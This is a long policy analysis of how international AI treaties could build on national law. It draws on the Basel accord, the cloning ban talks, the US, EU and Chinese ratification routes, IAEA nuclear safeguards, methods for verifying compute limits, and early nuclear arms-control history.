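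In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal for how to measure banks' capital and how much to require. New York and London were the leading centres of international banking, and Japan's fast-growing banks, which held relatively little capital, needed to operate in both. If the two governments applied their standard to every foreign bank that wanted a licence, other countries' banks would have to meet a rule their governments had no part in writing. Those governments began to see negotiating in Basel as better than staying out.

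The committee published a draft in December 1987, and the central bank governors approved the final accord in July 1988. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, gives two aims for the accord: to make the banking system more stable and to remove a source of unequal competition. Its central rule was

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

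Each kind of asset counts according to its risk. Under the original weights, loans to companies counted in full, most home mortgages at half their value and bonds of rich-country governments at zero. A bank with $100 million of each would have $150 million of risk-weighted assets (100 + 50 + 0) and need capital of at least 8% of that, or $12 million.

All the committee's members had adopted the standard by 1993, and most other countries with international banks followed. The committee's decisions are recommendations, not treaty obligations. Members are expected to carry them out, and national law makes them binding on banks. The supervisors had little need for a treaty, because they could already set capital rules at home and refuse licences to foreign banks. A treaty would have required parliamentary ratification and made the formula harder to revise.

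The same flexibility lets governments retreat. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the latest version of the Basel rules by a year because it was unclear when or how fully the United States would apply them. The wish for equal competition, which had helped raise capital standards in 1988, delayed them this time.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the 1987 announcement would be an agreement between the United States and the EU to apply one set of safety requirements to every developer that wanted to sell in either market. Few companies could give up both. But the United States has no such requirements and has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. Even with an agreement, regulators would have no simple figure to enforce, because they cannot calculate the risk from a model the way bank supervisors calculate capital from audited accounts.

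### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a more formal way to use market access. They assume that the leading AI states have already begun to regulate at home, and they would then create an International AI Organization. The scheme has five steps:

1. The organization and national regulators agree on minimum standards. These might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
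2. The organization certifies countries. It checks whether each country has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can enforce them. Regulators continue to deal with companies in their own country.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products that incorporate AI from uncertified ones.
4. They also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. In the stronger version, a country must write both trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

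Because the scheme certifies countries, foreign inspectors would not need routine access to a company's models, which should reduce the fear of espionage. The fifth step deals with a common weakness in international agreements, which is that every government would like someone else to bear the burden of punishing a violator. Under this scheme each member punishes automatically, and governments would have to act together to stop the punishment. Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version would be harder to launch and that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

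The proposed jurisdictional certification scheme would start with a few major countries and let trade pressure bring in the rest, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban did. But the scheme does not need a treaty, because members would restrict trade under their own laws. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) lists "Not requiring a treaty" among the scheme's advantages. Two of its three models, the organisations for civil aviation and shipping, rest on treaties, but the third, the Financial Action Task Force, does not. The task force assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short.

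In 2023 Trager and colleagues thought countries would probably soon introduce licensing, or something close to it, and liability for harm. By December 2026 China's filing system for public services was the closest equivalent to licensing among the leading powers, and neither the EU nor any American state licensed the training of frontier models. The United States would fail certification because it has no federal statute on frontier developers. The other members would then have to ban American AI products, and they would be unlikely to control chip exports without the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

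The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can check a refrigerator for a banned coolant, but cannot easily tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Bayer is more doubtful about the whole approach, arguing that an international body can compel cooperation only if it controls a bottleneck, as the organisation that manages internet domain names does. Bayer thinks computing power, data and algorithms are too widely available to serve as one, and cites DeepSeek's success as an example. This is close to Ball's view of chip controls and contradicts Belfield's, at least over the longer term.

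The scheme covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer and hope that civilian regulation will test some of the methods.

### Why bans on cloning did not become a worldwide treaty

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human reproductive cloning, which means implanting a cloned embryo to produce a baby. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, all UN members agreed that the treaty should outlaw reproductive cloning. The subject looked ready for the last of the five steps, in which a treaty records rules that states already share.

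The talks failed over therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo for research and do not implant it. Costa Rica, with American support, proposed a treaty that banned both this and reproductive cloning. Belgium proposed one that banned only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about research. Many supporters of the wider ban believed that an embryo was a human life, and that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply that creating and destroying embryos for research was acceptable. Countries that allowed the research would not sign a treaty that banned it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *U.N. Divided* reports that the supporters of a total ban always had more votes, but never enough for a binding worldwide treaty.

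In November 2004 the UN's legal committee avoided a divisive vote by agreeing to work on a declaration that Italy had proposed in place of both treaty texts. The General Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, so only 44% of the members voted for it. The declaration called on states to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicted with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments could read this wording as a ban on all human cloning or only on the kinds they already considered wrong.

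The declaration changed little in the countries that had opposed it. Britain, South Korea and the Netherlands said they would continue with therapeutic cloning. According to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*, Britain's delegate complained that the Assembly had missed the chance to ban reproductive cloning because some states would not accept that others might allow strictly controlled research. Belgium regretted that the text had divided states when it should have united them.

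Europe does have a binding treaty on cloning, a protocol the Council of Europe adopted in 1998. It forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another but leaves each country to define "human being". Countries therefore didn't have to agree on whether an embryo counts as one, and Belgium later proposed much the same solution at the UN. Shared national rules could therefore become a treaty among a smaller group of countries willing to leave the hardest question open.

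The UN may also have failed because no country needed the treaty very much. In the terms of the earlier two-country example, a state that banned reproductive cloning got most of what it wanted from its own ban and almost nothing from its neighbour's, since a cloned child born abroad does its citizens little harm. Governments therefore had little to lose if the talks failed. If the dangers of advanced AI cross borders, governments that believed in them would have more reason to compromise.

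The disagreement over what a treaty should leave out could easily recur. Suppose that most governments agreed to forbid AI systems that nobody could control. Some might still reject a treaty that omitted autonomous weapons, because they would see the omission as permission to build them, while others would reject any mention of weapons. Bayer's plan to leave contested values out of the treaty has the same problem. Belgium's proposal had already left out the contested question, and its opponents objected to that omission.

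### Treaties that record existing practice

Even a successful treaty may achieve little if it only writes down what its members already do. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) bases this objection on a treaty's depth, which is how much it changes what states do.

Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may make as few mistakes as before because it has switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to sign and tend to avoid promises they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may show only that the promises were easy.

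In their mathematical example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods and consider lowering both tariffs together. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods can protect a 5% cut, but even a threat to end cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the example's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

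Oil pollution from ships shows the difference. Between 1954 and 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged many times the legal amount. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. A port could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

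A short AI treaty that recorded only the shared national rules would be shallow for the EU and California, which already have those rules, so their compliance would not show that they would also obey a limit on training. Downs and colleagues also counted the Montreal Protocol as shallow, but they relied on economists whom Swanson and Mason later contradicted.

One reply is that the depth of a treaty differs between members and changes over time:

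depth for a state = effort the treaty requires − effort the state would make anyway

Suppose a treaty requires 10 units of safety effort, and its depth for each country is the effort it requires beyond what that country would make anyway. The depth is zero for a founding member that already makes 10 units and 8 for a latecomer that makes 2. If a new government in the founding state would have cut its effort to 4, the depth for that state rises to 6, provided that the government complies. A treaty that requires nothing new of its founders when they sign it could therefore still constrain latecomers and the founders' future governments.

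But both benefits depend on enforcement. The latecomer has to make 8 more units of effort, so it will probably stay out unless membership brings money or trade. The new government may also disregard the treaty, as the American pause on bribery cases in 2025 showed. The bribery convention at least gave other members a legal basis for objecting, which no country has when the United States withdraws a voluntary AI policy.

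States can also tighten a shallow treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to strengthen the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds all of them without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a computing threshold or add a compulsory test. The treaty would have to include the procedure from the start, and governments might be reluctant to commit in advance to limits they had not yet seen.

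Downs and colleagues agree that cooperation may begin with easy promises, but they expect more demanding obligations to require stronger enforcement. World trade followed that pattern. Under the old trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments took on more demanding rules in the 1990s and created the WTO, they made rulings stand unless every member voted to reject them.

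They also suggest that a small group of committed states may be able to agree on more than a large one, though they say they do not know how often states must choose between deeper commitments and wider membership. A small AI treaty could set strict limits without waiting for reluctant governments. But if it left out the United States or China, those limits would not bind many of the companies that build the most advanced systems.

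## What national law contributes to joining a treaty and checking compliance

A government that wants to join an AI treaty needs legal authority to consent to it. It then has to convince other governments that companies on its territory are complying. Domestic AI law can help with both, and in the United States and the EU it can also change who has to approve the treaty.

### How the United States joins a treaty

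American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does, for agreements that the president submits to the Senate. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve, and they can attach conditions that the president has to accept before ratifying. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress, cites an estimate that more than 90% of the country's international agreements skip this process. They are executive agreements, which also bind the United States under international law. The president's authority to make one can come from three places:

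- Congress can authorise it by ordinary law, which both houses pass. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement and the WTO this way.
- An earlier treaty that the Senate approved can authorise further agreements under it. This could suit a framework convention with later protocols, although senators have sometimes disputed how much a particular treaty authorised.
- The Constitution gives the president some powers of his own, which supported the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War.

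Approval by both houses usually needs 60 senators, instead of the 67 needed for a treaty, plus a majority in the House. With their 56 seats in the new Senate, the Democrats would be 11 votes short for a treaty and four short for a bill. Neither shortfall matters much while the president is opposed, because only the president can negotiate and ratify.

Congress can also give its approval in advance. The CLOUD Act of 2018 authorised the executive branch to make data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. A federal AI law could contain a similar clause for agreements with countries that impose equivalent duties on their developers. The president would then not need a second vote from Congress years later.

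The president has fewer ways to join an agreement that resembles arms control. Mulligan notes that some scholars think the Constitution requires the Senate process for such agreements, though no court has settled which subjects require it. A 1961 statute also bars the president from agreeing to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a Senate-approved treaty or further legislation. President Nixon used legislation in 1972, when both houses approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles.

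### Joining the mercury convention without a vote

In a more contested route, the president relies on domestic laws that don't mention an international agreement. The clearest example is the Minamata Convention, which restricts the use of mercury in products, industry, mining and trade. Delegates from over 140 countries agreed the text in January 2013 after three years of talks. According to the EPA's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*, the agency worked closely with the State Department in the negotiations, so the officials who regulated mercury at home helped to write the international rules.

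The United States signed the Minamata Convention on Mercury on 6 November 2013 and deposited its "instrument of acceptance", which has the same legal effect as ratification, the same day. UNEP's *Global Treaty on Mercury Pollution Gets Boost from United States* (2013) reports that the United States was the first country to do both. Congress did not vote on the convention. The State Department said the country had already done much to reduce mercury pollution and could carry out the convention "under existing legislative and regulatory authority".

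The international law blog post *Doesn’t the U.S. Senate Care about Mercury?* (Opinio Juris, 2013) asked which statutes the department meant, and whether they authorised the government to join an international regime or only to regulate mercury. Mulligan describes the wider dispute. Defenders of this route think the president needs no specific authorisation if he already has the domestic power to carry out an agreement, no law has to change and Congress has not expressly objected. Critics reply that the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress must authorise the agreement itself. The Obama administration used reasoning similar to the defenders' to join the Paris Agreement on climate change.

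Congress does at least learn about agreements that a president joins without its approval. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the original Case Act required the secretary of state to send executive agreements to Congress within 60 days of their entry into force. But a later president can easily withdraw from such an agreement, also without approval. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Senate approval gives only partial protection. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Senate-approved treaty on missile defences in 2002 without asking the Senate.

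When the United States accepted the Minamata Convention, it declared that amendments to the convention's annexes would bind it only if it deposited a new instrument accepting them, according to the convention's *United States of America* page. This makes sense for an agreement that rests on existing law, because a stricter annex might require more than that law allows. It also prevents other parties from tightening American obligations by a vote, as parties to the ozone treaty can for chemicals it already covers.

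A president could probably follow this route for an agreement like Belfield's on chips, because the federal government's strong powers over exports would allow the president to carry it out without new legislation. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to demand reports of large training runs, and a later president might try that again. But no federal statute covers safety plans, audits or incident reports from frontier developers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the president would have a much better argument for joining a treaty that contained those duties.

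California's law cannot fill the gap, because the Constitution forbids states from making treaties and the president cannot promise foreign governments that California will keep its statute. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not support visits by foreign inspectors to private data centres or a limit on training. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress had to pass a separate law in 1998 to let international inspectors enter private chemical plants.

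### How EU law moves treaty power to Brussels

When the EU passes an internal law, the power to make treaties on the same subject can move from its member states to the EU. The rule comes from a dispute about lorry and bus drivers. In 1962 five of the six members of the European Economic Community signed an agreement with other European countries on the working conditions of crews who drove across borders. Too few states ratified it, and talks on a revised version began in 1967. In March 1969 the Community adopted its own regulation on drivers' hours. A year later the Council, in which national ministers meet, decided that the six governments would conclude the revised agreement themselves. The Commission sued, arguing that the power now belonged to the Community.

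The Court of Justice (1971) accepted the principle, which lawyers call the ERTA doctrine after the road transport agreement's English initials. Once the Community adopts common rules, its members may no longer take on obligations to outside countries, alone or together, that affect those rules. The Commission still lost the case because the talks had begun before the regulation existed, and the judges thought that announcing a new division of powers so late might have put the agreement at risk.

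Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now contains the doctrine, giving the EU exclusive power to conclude an agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The Council of the European Union applied this to AI in April 2026, when it approved the Council of Europe's convention. Its *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains that the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act and related laws that only the EU, not its members, should join. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

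The AI Act therefore helps the EU join a treaty in roughly the way mercury statutes helped the American president, and on firmer legal ground. The Commission negotiates the agreement, the European Parliament consents to it and the Council concludes it. For a subject like this one, the Council needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so one reluctant government cannot block the agreement. National parliaments do not have to ratify it.

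The doctrine also prevents member states from joining some treaties on their own. France, for example, could not join Britain and Canada in a small treaty that changed how the EU treats models on its market. A member state that wanted stricter rules than the AI Act would have to persuade the rest of the EU first. This makes it harder to start with a small group of committed states, as Downs and colleagues suggest doing.

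The EU has exclusive power only over matters that its common rules cover. The Council stated that governments should assess any future AI agreement on its own features, and that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Both the EU and its members would probably have to ratify a treaty that covered military AI, which can take many years. The EU and Canada signed a trade agreement of this kind in 2016, and nine years later several national parliaments had still not ratified it.

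### Who ratifies in China

China's cabinet, the State Council, negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president then issues the ratification. The committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. A 1990 law requires its approval for political treaties and for any agreement that conflicts with Chinese legislation. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself.

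Domestic law also affects the formal route in China, because an agreement that fits existing legislation is less likely to need the Standing Committee's approval. This would hardly matter for a treaty on advanced AI, since the leaders of the Communist Party would decide whether to join and the Standing Committee would be very unlikely to refuse. China can put a treaty into effect faster than the United States once it wants one, but it can also leave a treaty unratified indefinitely, as it has done with the nuclear test ban treaty it signed in 1996.

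### What governments could promise under existing law

Courts have tested very little of this for AI, so these entries are estimates of what each government could promise in December 2026 without new legislation.

| Treaty duty | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Needs a federal statute | AI Act covers models on the market | Needs wider rules than those on public services |
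| Limits on chip exports | Export-control law probably suffices | Existing export rules cover much of it | Export-control law probably suffices |
| A cap on training runs | Needs a statute | Needs new EU law | Needs new rules |
| Foreign inspectors in private data centres | Needs a statute | Probably needs EU and national law | Needs new law |
| Limits on military AI | Senate approval or an act of Congress | Each member state decides | Standing Committee would probably have to ratify |

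Existing law gives governments the most authority to carry out the treaty duties that would change their behaviour least. Chip exports are the exception, because governments already have the legal power to control them and an agreement could be demanding. Legislators almost everywhere would have to give new approval for a cap on training or a right of inspection, whether governments passed national laws or agreed the treaty first.

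### How nuclear inspectors use national records

Once a treaty is in force, its members need ways to verify that the others are complying. Nuclear safeguards are the most developed example. The IAEA uses them to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it starts from each state's own records. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty require each state to set up a national system to account for and control its nuclear material. Power stations and fuel plants keep records, and a national authority reports the totals to the agency.

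Inspectors then count items such as fuel rods and containers, take measurements of their own and compare the results with the state's figures and the operators' records, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone moved material between visits. The underlying sum is simple:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − measured closing stock

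If a plant begins the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and sends out 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 547 kg, they have to explain the missing 3 kg, which could be due to theft, measurement error or dust in the pipes. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, so accounting alone cannot show whether material was stolen from the largest plants.

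Good national records make compliance much easier to check. According to IAEA guidance, state declarations are the basis of the agency's checks, and their quality and timeliness greatly affect how efficient those checks are. The agency still has to help some countries produce these declarations. In 2024 it was training national officials and had launched a new round of its assistance programme, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

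This supports the view that a treaty cannot work without national regulation, but not that the regulation must come first. The United States had controlled its nuclear material by law since the 1940s, but many other countries built systems to account for theirs because a safeguards agreement required them to.

Accurate records can also mislead if they are incomplete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the IAEA checked the material Iraq had declared. In March 1995, the agency's board reiterated that safeguards should verify whether declarations are complete as well as correct (IAEA 2013). Inspectors later gained wider access and made more use of satellite images, environmental samples and information from other governments.

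### The same records for AI

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear material, because they are physical objects, few companies can make them, and a developer needs thousands to train a leading model. A national register would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors could check it the way they check nuclear accounts. The chips in the country at the start of the year, plus production and imports, minus exports and scrapped chips, should equal the number the inspectors count. No major jurisdiction keeps a complete register like this. The EU has a small part of one, because it requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy use.

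Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium. Diverted plutonium would be missing from the stock, but a chip can be used to train a forbidden model without leaving its rack. Inspectors would therefore also need records of how the chips were used, starting with reports of large training runs. The EU comes closest to requiring these reports, since a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold for systemic risk.

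A verifier could then compare the computing that a site had available with the amount it could explain:

unexplained computing = total capacity − work the verifier has confirmed

A site with 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If inspectors confirm 95% of the work, about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations remain unexplained, far too few for a forbidden run of 10²⁶. But 40 such sites would have about 1.2 × 10²⁶ unexplained operations, so a state that could link the sites might hide a whole forbidden run. Small percentage errors cause the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

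The other national records would help inspectors decide where to look. An incident report might describe abilities that a developer had not declared. Inspectors can check an audit's findings instead of starting from nothing, provided the auditor used a method they recognise. Employees may know about a project that appears in no record, and both California and the EU protect those who report certain breaches of AI law. That protection mostly covers reports to domestic authorities. An engineer who gave the same information to a foreign inspector could be breaking laws on trade secrets or classified information, so a treaty would have to require its members to protect reports to inspectors too.

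### Which methods are ready

Two long surveys cover the technical options for verifying compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) was written by Scher and Thiergart for MIRI, which advocates a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Kulp and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation RAND, draws on 18 interviews with experts. Both surveys examine what would convince a government whose rival is actively trying to cheat, which is a much harder test than catching a careless company.

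Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that the computing a state declares follows the rules and checking that the state has no large undeclared computing. For the declared part, verifiers need to know which models, data and code the chips actually used. They can then run whatever tests the treaty specifies.

| Method | How it would work | Main limits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
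| Physical inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Needs access; may miss hidden sites | Usable now |
| Location checks by chip | Response times to known servers show roughly where a chip is | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location | Needs more secure chips |
| Security features inside chips | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; old chips may need replacing | Unsolved technical problems |
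| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | In development; could fit existing chips |
| Sensors and repeated work | Power meters estimate total use; trusted computers repeat samples | Needs computers that both sides consider secure | In development |
| Limits on connections | Groups of chips can run a model but cannot exchange enough data to train a large one together | Needs physical access and monitoring | Minor changes to existing technology |
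| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Hard to prove findings to others | Ready; one state can act alone |

In Scher and Thiergart's example of the limit on connections, inspectors let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allow only a slow link to the outside. The link can carry the text that a chatbot's users send and receive, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange while they train a model together. Inspectors would not need to see the developer's code, which removes one of the main objections to inspection.

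Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they examined need years of research before anyone could use them. They are still fairly optimistic, because inspectors and cameras can replace much of the missing technology if a government grants enough physical access. The difficulty then becomes political rather than technical, since the governments that most need the unfinished technology are those that trust each other too little to let inspectors in.

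The two surveys differ somewhat on whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective and point to strong precedents, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. That caution seems right for a small state project that selects its staff for loyalty and can punish their families. Secrets would be harder to keep at a large commercial laboratory, where engineers often move to competitors.

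To check safety tests, verifiers must be sure they are testing the model the developer really uses, and neither side wants the other to steal its model or test questions. Chips with protected areas of memory can run code both sides have approved without revealing either side's data, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even a secure test would be of limited value if it measured the wrong thing, and they describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages.

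Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also do harm by exposing secrets, slowing innovation and concentrating power in whoever controls the monitoring. Some devices that monitor chips could also switch them off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They would also limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt universities and most companies.

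National regulators could do much of the preparation. Both surveys note that the same methods would help to enforce domestic law. A regulator could pay for prototypes, test them at willing companies and hire experts to try to defeat them, without a foreign partner. This is good evidence for the readiness claim, since a government that had done this work could offer other states a tested system when talks began. There may also be a commercial reason to do it. Baker and colleagues argue that governments that could verify how foreign buyers use chips could replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules, which would let chipmakers sell more. Nvidia, which has opposed most limits on its sales, might support that.

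Scher and Thiergart also describe a situation in which no treaty would be needed, at least for a while. If export controls and very strong security kept the United States well ahead, it could control frontier development through domestic law alone. That situation will not last if Ball is right that China will build its own supply of chips.

### Why a fixed threshold loses its grip

Many of these methods check whether a training run exceeded a set number of operations. Scher and Thiergart use that number as a proxy for danger. They think an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, but researchers still understand AI safety too poorly to discuss that goal easily. The proxy becomes less reliable over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

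Suppose that algorithms become three times more efficient each year and that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today. After *t* years it needs

10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

That is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A treaty with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then not cover a model that needed only a ninth as many. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would still cover it, but only for about another month.

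Hiding the run also becomes easier. The site with 20,000 chips would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, about 2,200 of the same chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time, and after four years about 250 could. By then the project would be too small for the methods Baker and colleagues describe. Spreading training over many sites also makes it easier to hide, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

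Whether a computing threshold remains useful as algorithms improve depends on the treaty's aim. A fixed threshold may work for years if the aim is to monitor the most capable systems of the day, because leading developers usually use efficiency gains to build better systems and keep increasing their computing as well. If the aim is to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands, the threshold has to fall about as fast as algorithms improve. Each reduction would bring in more developers, including many whose models were harmless.

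National regulators can adjust their rules more easily than treaty members can. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold without a new law. A treaty could give a similar power to an expert body or a vote of its members, but a government can refuse to be bound automatically by later changes, as the United States did in its declaration on the mercury treaty. The threshold should fall every year, and if the United States did the same with an AI treaty, each reduction would bind it only with its consent.

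A system's capabilities also depend on more than its main training run. Developers increasingly improve models afterwards and let them use more computing power when they answer. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover both practices. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on detecting unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use to later research. A ban on connecting AI to nuclear weapons, for example, would need different checks, since a state could break it with a legally trained model.

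### What national regulators do not see

The national records that a treaty could build on mostly cover commercial activity. All the main AI laws exclude military systems, so a civilian regulator usually has no right to ask about them and no information about them to declare. The EU made this exclusion explicit when its Council told the Commission not to discuss national security uses of AI at meetings of the Council of Europe convention's members. If a treaty relied on civilian registers, a government could accurately report moving chips to a military site without inspectors learning how the chips were used there.

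A regulator also works for the government it may need to expose. Treaty partners need to detect violations that a state hides from them, but domestic law is designed to catch companies that hide things from the state. A government running a forbidden project will leave it off the national register and won't send auditors to it. National records still help somewhat, because a false declaration has to agree with sales figures, electricity bills and the accounts of foreign chipmakers. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not always have to find the hidden project.

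Secret sites are easier to rule out if inspectors can track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings, partly because a state can spread a training run over many ordinary-looking data centres. But tracking works only if a chip register begins before too many chips have gone to unknown owners. Smugglers have already moved some past American export controls, and Chinese factories make others that no foreign government counts. Each year without a register makes it harder to account for the chips already in circulation, which is a reason to start a national one even if a treaty looks remote.

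When a company uses an AI system only internally, the company is known and its data centres are easy to find, but there is a gap in the law. Even California's law, which covers in-house models, depends on the developer's own summaries. Chip-level monitoring would work better here than a product law, since a network tap records the same traffic whether or not the company sells the model.

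## Treaties made after states had built the weapons

The regulate-first argument assumes that after companies or states build powerful AI systems, governments will accept limits on the systems they have. Weapons are a hard test of that assumption, because a government that limits its own weapons may end up weaker than a rival that cheats. States have agreed to limit weapons they already held, but mostly when the limits barely constrained them or mainly constrained other states.

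### The Baruch Plan and the Atomic Energy Act

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it worked on national and international rules at the same time. The most detailed international plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the group did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a UN authority to own all the uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have them all if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the group also warned that a body that only policed others would not know enough to recognise new threats.

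President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep making bombs through the early stages. If the process then broke down, the United States would know where the Soviet uranium was and would have given up almost nothing. Days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko presented a counterproposal that put the early risk on the United States instead. Every state would destroy its bombs within three months, the veto would remain, and states would punish violators under national law.

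The Baruch Plan won ten votes in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended its chances. A forum post, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, compares the episode to a scenario in which the United States offers to pause AI and a rival blocks the offer. The order of the plan's stages helps explain the Soviet refusal.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that summer. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the law moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission but kept the wartime secrecy. The act's stated policy put "the common defense and security" above every other aim, including world peace, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946).

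The Act prepared for a treaty in Section 8, on the effect of international agreements (GovInfo, 2009), which said that a later agreement would override any conflicting part of the Act. But the Act barred sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. American law still contains a similar rule on sharing nuclear secrets, with exceptions, according to GovInfo.

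Zaidi and Dafoe think the fight over the domestic atomic energy law made an international agreement harder to reach. Conservatives who wanted military control at home also sided with the military against international control. Scientists were the main lobby for international control, but they spent much of 1946 campaigning for a civilian commission. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes that campaign. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Campaigners for AI rules could also have to divide their attention if a federal bill and a treaty came up together.

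The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even with better management. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined". Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like preparation for an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power between the two countries as one of the few changes that might have produced an agreement, since it would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

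### The test moratorium and the treaty of 1963

The American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Both countries then developed hydrogen bombs and tested them in the open air. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and researchers later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The weapons were now visibly harming people far from any war, and advocates of regulating first expect AI to do the same.

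The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. They had made matching announcements but signed no treaty, so each leader could end the moratorium with an order. The pause lasted almost three years, though France was not part of it and tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history, while the United States resumed within weeks.

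Talks on a permanent ban stalled over underground tests. Seismometers could not reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three.

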